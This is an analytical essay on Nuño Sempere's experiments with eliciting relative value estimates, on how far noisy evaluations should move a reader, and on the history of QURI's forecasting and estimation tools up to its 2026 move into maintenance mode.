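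Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in values or knowledge. Contradictions within one person's answers are clearer evidence of noise. Misha Yagudin's chain of comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when he compared them directly. Leech tried hard to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but for one pair his direct answer was a ratio of 10 and his chain implied 50,000. Sempere had planned to treat the group's combined answer as close to the truth and build a forecasting system on it, but after seeing the results he first wanted better ways to collect and combine estimates.

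*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) describes the second experiment, which allowed more time and some discussion. Sempere again recruited six researchers, four of them from the first group, and asked them to value nine grants, this time by giving ranges they were 90% confident in. They all used the app, and all but one also used a second method, which compared each grant with a reference grant and then compared the reference grants with a year's work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Sempere was surprised that, in many cases, the ranges a researcher gave for the same grant under the two methods didn't overlap.

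About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates, which mostly did overlap. Sempere took this as a weak sign of accuracy, which seems right. For a grant to an Oxford group working on AI governance, one researcher's range was 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any other estimate. Two others gave −16 to 54 and 48 to 90, which overlap only between 48 and 54. The estimates may have converged because the discussion spread useful facts, or because people moved towards whoever sounded most confident. Sempere suggested testing this by having a separate group make its own estimates.

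For important decisions, he recommended the slower method of writing out a project's pathway to impact and putting a number on each step. He tried this quickly for the Oxford group. He guessed a 12% chance that someone would build human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder. He also guessed that the group would then improve the odds of a good outcome by five percentage points. He reported that the group cut the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster by 0.081 percentage points, but his numbers multiply to 0.16. When he replaced them with ranges and changed his mind about the last step, he got 0.52. The slower method is evidently noisy too, but it lets anyone check the multiplication, or reject the 30% and keep the rest, which isn't possible with a bare statement that one grant is worth 3.3 times another.

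### How far a noisy score should move a reader

Standard statistics gives a rule for how much weight to put on a noisy score. Suppose that projects' true quality varies around a known average, that evaluators' errors are random and unrelated to quality, and that both follow a bell curve. Then:

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Variance measures spread. The prior variance is how much projects really differ, and the noise variance is how much scores would differ if many evaluators scored the same project. A reader should start from the average and move towards the score by the fraction given by the weight.

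Suppose the average project deserves 50 points, and the prior variance and the noise variance are both 100, so the weight is one half. If a project scores 60, which is 10 points above average, the reader should add only half of that difference to the average and estimate its true quality at about 55. If the noise variance were 400, the weight would be one fifth and the estimate would be 52.

This weight makes Sempere's worry precise. People trust an evaluation too much if they move their estimate further towards its score than the weight justifies, and too little if they don't move it far enough. With equal variances, the best estimate is 55, so a reader who accepts the score of 60 and one who ignores it and stays at 50 are both off by 5 points.

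Trusting an evaluation too much does harm when it changes a decision. Suppose a quick review with a noise variance of 400 gives Project A 60 points, and a careful review with a noise variance of 25 gives Project B 57. A funder who takes the scores at face value picks A. But if the funder gives the careful review a weight of 0.8 and the quick one 0.2, the adjusted scores are 55.6 for B and 52 for A, so the funder should pick B.

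The rule makes more sense applied to logarithms, because the estimates in Sempere's experiments differed by factors of ten or more. If the variances are equal, someone told that a project is 100 times as valuable as a typical one should believe it is about 10 times as valuable. The experiments aren't enough to calculate the correct weight, because nobody knows how much the true values of the works and grants differ. But Yagudin's two answers for one pair differed by a factor of 12 and Leech's by a factor of 5,000, so a reader should discount a single quick estimate heavily.

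Averaging helps if the errors are independent. Four independent evaluators cut a noise variance of 100 to 25, which raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.8. Averaging does much less for mistakes that the evaluators share. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, so they may well have shared some blind spots, and an hour of discussion could have added more.

### Whether anyone acts on evaluations

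The warm reception and funders' interest that had reassured Sempere about buy-in were both real. The two reviews from June 2021 have scores of 194 and 193 on Sempere's forum profile, compared with 30 for the post with the diagrams. The executive director of EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, had suggested paying perhaps $2,000 for any evaluation of its funds that readers rated highly enough, whatever the evaluation concluded.

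Linch Zhang, the commenter who considered this weak evidence, later took part in the first experiment. In the discussion under Sempere's post, he suggested that funders might pay for an evaluation on the small chance that it would be useful, or because paying makes them look receptive to criticism. Funders could pay for either reason without being willing to change direction if the evaluation is unfavorable.

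The wiki grant supports Sempere's view, since the fund both paid for an evaluation and acted on it. Daniel and colleagues also said they would like to fund more evaluations of their grantees. But Sempere's verdict was mostly favourable and the change he prompted required little of the fund. The case therefore doesn't show what the fund would have done if he had told it to stop paying, which is the kind of verdict Zhang's doubt was about.

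Another evaluator's experience supports Zhang. When Eevee (2023) asked the EA Forum *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, the first answer came from Larks, who had written long comparisons of AI safety charities for many years. Larks said the work had become huge and somewhat painful, and that it was never clear how many people it helped. The comparisons got a lot of votes, but so did posts that took far less effort. Larks had little other feedback, though some donors may have followed the advice without saying so. An evaluator can work for years without knowing whether anyone uses the results, so a warm reception is poor evidence of influence.

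In none of these cases did a funder clearly trust Sempere too much. The Infrastructure Fund combined his view with its own impressions, roughly as the formula recommends. But excessive trust would be hard to detect, because a funder who copied an evaluator's verdict would have little reason to admit it. Sempere's many warnings may also have kept his readers from trusting him too much, which would be a greater risk with a more confident evaluator.

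By mid-2022 Sempere sounded less sure about buy-in. In the criminal justice review, he proposed that Open Philanthropy offer its advisers bets on whether it would regret particular grants. He thought it would be hard to change its decisions this way, but the bets were also meant to move money to altruistic people with better judgment. He also suspected that someone who had seen the problem in 2017 would have struggled to point it out in a way Open Philanthropy found useful.

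Three months later, Sempere estimated that evaluating every EA grant by the method in his second experiment would take the equivalent of half to two full-time workers, less than he had expected. But he did not think anyone was particularly likely to use such comparisons to evaluate unevaluated grants, perhaps because the people who could do it had more valuable projects of their own.

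## What QURI did with the theory from 2021 to 2026

Sempere kept publishing evaluations and estimates on the EA Forum for about eighteen months after the post, until May 2023. During that time he also ran a $5,000 contest to quantify the impact of the careers that 80,000 Hours ranks highest. In *Gossip*, a page of dated notes on his website, he recorded adding a consulting page in May 2023 and wrote the following February that consulting was going "extremely well".

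Sempere now says he "used to do research" at QURI. Neither his profile nor Gooen's closing announcement, *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, gives a date or a reason for his departure. Gooen wrote only that Sempere was a full-time researcher there for a few years, and that Slava Matyuhin then joined full-time as a software engineer.

QURI therefore came to depend mostly on software, one of the two subjects whose diagrams Sempere was least satisfied with. The diagrams probably had little to do with this. Gooen (2025) wrote in *Introducing Squiggle AI* that work on Squiggle, QURI's main program, had begun more than three years earlier. That was around the time Sempere posted the diagrams, or before. Gooen's announcements of QURI's last two tools explain at length what the tools are for and never mention the diagrams. Each tool fits somewhere on the diagrams, but they are so broad that almost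 anything QURI might have built would fit too.

### Metaforecast

Astral Codex Ten gave Sempere $10,000 to continue Metaforecast, his search tool for forecasts, after people who worked in forecasting told the blog's author that they valued it. Sempere hired a developer. According to *Metaforecast late 2022 update* (Sempere, 2022), each question now had a chart of its past probabilities, users could group questions into dashboards, and other programs could fetch the data automatically.

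Most of these additions showed forecasts to people who weren't looking for them. The forecasting site Global Guessing embedded a dashboard on markets and inflation in its pages. QURI also connected Metaforecast to a Twitter bot, a Discord chat bot and the research assistant Elicit, but did not keep the Elicit version up to date. Sempere also wanted to put dashboards on the EA Forum, where some readers make grants.

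By then the developer had left, and Sempere was doing most of the work in his spare time. Astral Codex Ten nonetheless scored the project 8 out of 10 that month. The next report, the project's entry in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* from June 2025, says that the dashboards "didn't take off" and that upkeep had been a burden. It recommends a rival service because its operator "has more energy". A year later, Metaforecast had not been working for some time.

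Most of the praise for Metaforecast came from forecasters, who already knew where to find forecasts. The forecasting diagram depended on a different kind of user, someone who had a decision to make and didn't know that a relevant forecast existed. It is hard to find anyone who reports changing a decision because of something they found on Metaforecast.

### Guesstimate, Squiggle and Squiggle Hub

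Guesstimate and Squiggle are tools for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Guesstimate, which Gooen built before he started QURI, is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold a range. Squiggle is a small programming language that does the same for longer models. Gooen announced early access to Squiggle in August 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI.

Suppose someone is 90% confident that a course for young researchers costs $20,000 to $80,000 to run, and 90% confident that it leads 5 to 50 students to finish a useful project. Dividing the lowest cost by the most students, and the highest cost by the fewest, gives $400 to $16,000 per student. That is too wide for a 90% range, because the extremes are unlikely to coincide. Squiggle can draw thousands of pairs of values from the two ranges, divide each cost by its number of students, and report the range that contains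 90% of the answers. If the two quantities are unrelated and their logarithms follow bell curves, that range is about $660 to $9,700 per student.

This fits the step in the evaluation diagram where someone makes intuitive thinking systematic. A funder can also see which uncertain number matters most. Here that is the number of students, so the funder should learn more about it before arguing over the budget. But Squiggle only does the arithmetic, so if the true number of students is 2, the answer will be wrong however many values it draws.

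Some people clearly liked the tools. One programmer intended to use Squiggle frequently but also wanted its features alongside Python's standard statistical packages. *Announcing Squigglepy, a Python package for Squiggle* describes how the programmer rebuilt many of those features in Python, a much more popular language. This is good evidence that the ideas were useful, but it counts slightly against QURI's decision to maintain its own language. QURI also built Squiggle Hub, a free site for writing and sharing Squiggle models. A commenter on *Announcing Squiggle Hub* had got "a lot of value" out of Guesstimate, thought the new site was a big step up, and expected it to be useful in consulting, policy planning and finance.

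In 2026 Gooen wrote that "impactful researchers" still used Guesstimate and Squiggle, without naming any or saying how many. Usage figures for Guesstimate, Squiggle and Squiggle Hub are hard to find, as are named grants or policies that someone changed because of a model built in one of them. Such cases may well exist, since researchers who change their minds while using a tool have no particular reason to tell its makers. But QURI's case for these tools depended on what researchers did with the answers, and Gooen's announcements contain almost nothing about that.

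### Squiggle AI

Gooen had found that even highly skilled experts struggled with the small amount of programming Squiggle required and often made mistakes in their models. By mid-2024 most of Gooen's forum posts were about AI, and language models looked like a way around this problem. In January 2025 QURI released Squiggle AI, which lets users type a question in plain English. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a Squiggle program to answer it and fixes the program until it runs. It can then look for suspicious results and add explanations. A full run took up to three minutes and cost QURI 10 to 35 cents.

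One of Gooen's examples compares giving $1 billion to the Against Malaria Foundation with spending it to restore Notre-Dame. In the model, the donation produces 8 million years of healthy life and the restoration produces 9,000. That comes to $125 per year of healthy life for bed nets, within the range Sempere had used in his review of prison reform. Another example values the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, an estimate Gooen called "clearly overconfident".

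He acknowledged that QURI had no measure of how accurate the models were, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects. Separate runs on the same question often reached very different results, so he advised users to generate two to four models and then adjust them heavily. Several runs give some idea of the noise, but they aren't independent evaluations, because one language model wrote them all and will tend to leave out the same considerations each time.

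Squiggle AI is the only QURI tool with clear usage figures. Over a few months, 30 people outside the team ran it 168 times. At Gooen's prices, these runs cost QURI between $17 and $59, and building the tool took a few months of work. Gooen was its main user. He said it had cut the time he needed to build a model from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes, and the 20 or so people at his workshops strongly preferred it to writing code.

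Kaleem, a commenter, was using it to improve cost-effectiveness estimates in research on zakat, the charitable giving that Islam requires, and on animal welfare projects in an Islamic context. This was the most specific outside use reported in response to the announcement, and it was close to what QURI had hoped for. People will give zakat anyway, so a good estimate could direct the money to better projects, but Kaleem did not say whether any had been redirected.

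### RoastMyPost

QURI's last tool followed the pathway Sempere had thought might not work, in which criticism leads to better execution. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) introduced a site where language models and ordinary code check a blog post or research document. An author can choose separate checks for facts, spelling, arithmetic, links and faulty reasoning. Another check looks for yes-or-no predictions in the text, makes its own forecasts, and flags large differences between the two.

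An author can run RoastMyPost on a draft before anyone else has seen it. In principle, this avoids the risk to reputations that led Sempere to keep most of his verdicts on grantees private.

For many users, the criticism wasn't right often enough to be worth reading. Aidan Kankyoku tried the tool on an article and thought most of the flags he opened were misunderstandings. One marked a claim in his introduction as unsupported, though he spent most of the article supporting it. Another wrongly suggested that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimp. He found almost nothing that called for an edit. Jamie Harris had a similar impression but planned to try again.

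False alarms are a serious problem, especially for careful writers. Suppose a post makes 100 factual claims, two of which are false. A checker that catches one of the two and wrongly flags a tenth of the true claims will produce about eleven warnings, only one of them correct. An author who has already checked the facts may reasonably stop reading after the fifth warning.

Some feedback was more favorable. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Announcing RoastMyPost* said RoastMyPost had found two real problems in a post, but had also complained about leaps of logic that the second half of the post justified, probably because the software splits a document into pieces and checks each separately. David Reinstein found it useful, with limitations, for his own posts and for his work with The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research. These benefits are small, but they came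 through criticism from a cheap, error-prone tool.

Gooen recommended the tool for finding things a person should look at again, but said it was not reliable enough to decide what to publish. He expected to spend about a third of the coming year on it and asked for funding. Six months later he announced that he was leaving.

### Maintenance mode

On 19 June 2026, QURI announced the end of its research and its development of new software. It no longer has any full-time employees, though Gooen remains president of the board and a couple of contractors work part-time. QURI plans to keep Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost running, with security updates but no major changes. It is formally closing Metaforecast and its earlier forecasting site, Foretold, neither of which had worked for some time. It has enough money for at least four years of servers, upkeep and bookkeeping.

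Gooen gave three reasons. He had felt short of money for computing, he had become more worried that very powerful AI would arrive soon, and Google DeepMind had offered him a job in AI safety. After "a lot of deliberation" he decided the job had a higher expected value for him than continuing.

The shortage of money for computing had already affected the tools. When Gooen looked into one of Kankyoku's complaints, he concluded that a few more web searches would probably have prevented the mistake, at a higher cost. QURI had also put off building a formal test of Squiggle AI's quality, in large part because such tests are complex and expensive to run. But more money might not have improved RoastMyPost much. Gooen had tried letting the models choose how to investigate a document, and found this much slower and more expensive, with only slightly better results.

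QURI had depended on a few funders. By June 2022 it had received more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page. The Future Fund's money came from people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. The fund's staff wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, which came later, has also closed.

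In the comments on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, someone offered to take the organisation over and guessed this would need about $1 million over two years. Gooen replied that there was little to take over beyond a simple brand and a small community that knew its history. He was unsure how easily anyone could raise the money. QURI had mostly asked for much less, a year at a time, and had still found fundraising "definitely not trivial", because most EA funders now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks.

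Some money was available to people willing to start companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 438* advertised Surplus, a new incubator offering ten founders $100,000 each to build software for the public good, including tools for better reasoning. Gooen had considered making Guesstimate and Squiggle commercial but decided against it because he thought the market was small and a company would have had to change direction to grow. He also wanted to serve altruistic researchers and found selling to businesses less motivating.

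He added that he was unsure Squiggle could support a large company now that much more powerful language models had changed "the trade-offs around decision tools". Language models had at first made Squiggle easier to use, but someone who can get a decent estimate from a general-purpose chatbot has less reason to visit a specialized site. When a user asked whether RoastMyPost could search for earlier work on the same argument, Gooen said a simple version wouldn't be much better than asking Claude directly. QURI's tools still had the advantage of letting users inspect and change every assumption, which matters more to a careful evaluator than to someone who wants a quick answer.

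### Weak demand or a better offer

QURI's closure could be a sign that few people wanted this kind of work. The tools were free, so price can't explain why only 30 outsiders had tried Squiggle AI, or why Metaforecast's dashboards failed to catch on. Funders' reluctance is also more informative here than it would be for a charity that hands out malaria nets, because funders are among the people better evaluations are supposed to help. If Squiggle models had often helped them avoid bad grants, they would have had a selfish reason to keep QURI going.

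The other explanation is that Gooen got a better offer while funders were turning to other problems. The timing supports this, since QURI still had money for maintenance and he left for a particular job. FTX's collapse had nothing to do with whether cost-effectiveness models are useful. A funder who believes powerful AI is only a few years away may prefer technical safety research even while thinking Squiggle works well, because better estimates take time to have an effect.

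The second reading explains the closure better, but demand was probably part of Gooen's comparison too. If thousands of researchers had relied on Squiggle, staying would have been worth more, and a successor would have had more to take over. He was comparing DeepMind with QURI as it was in 2026, when he had been doing most of the work alone for a year. He might have seen the choice quite differently if QURI had had a larger team and a bigger computing budget.

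Neither reading helps much in judging whether forecasts and evaluations improve decisions once people use them. QURI seldom followed up with its users enough to find out, and Gooen's consulting for several EA organisations may have had effects that he hasn't described. The low usage is stronger evidence about the earlier step of getting busy people to adopt a new tool, but Sempere's diagrams were mostly about what happens after that.
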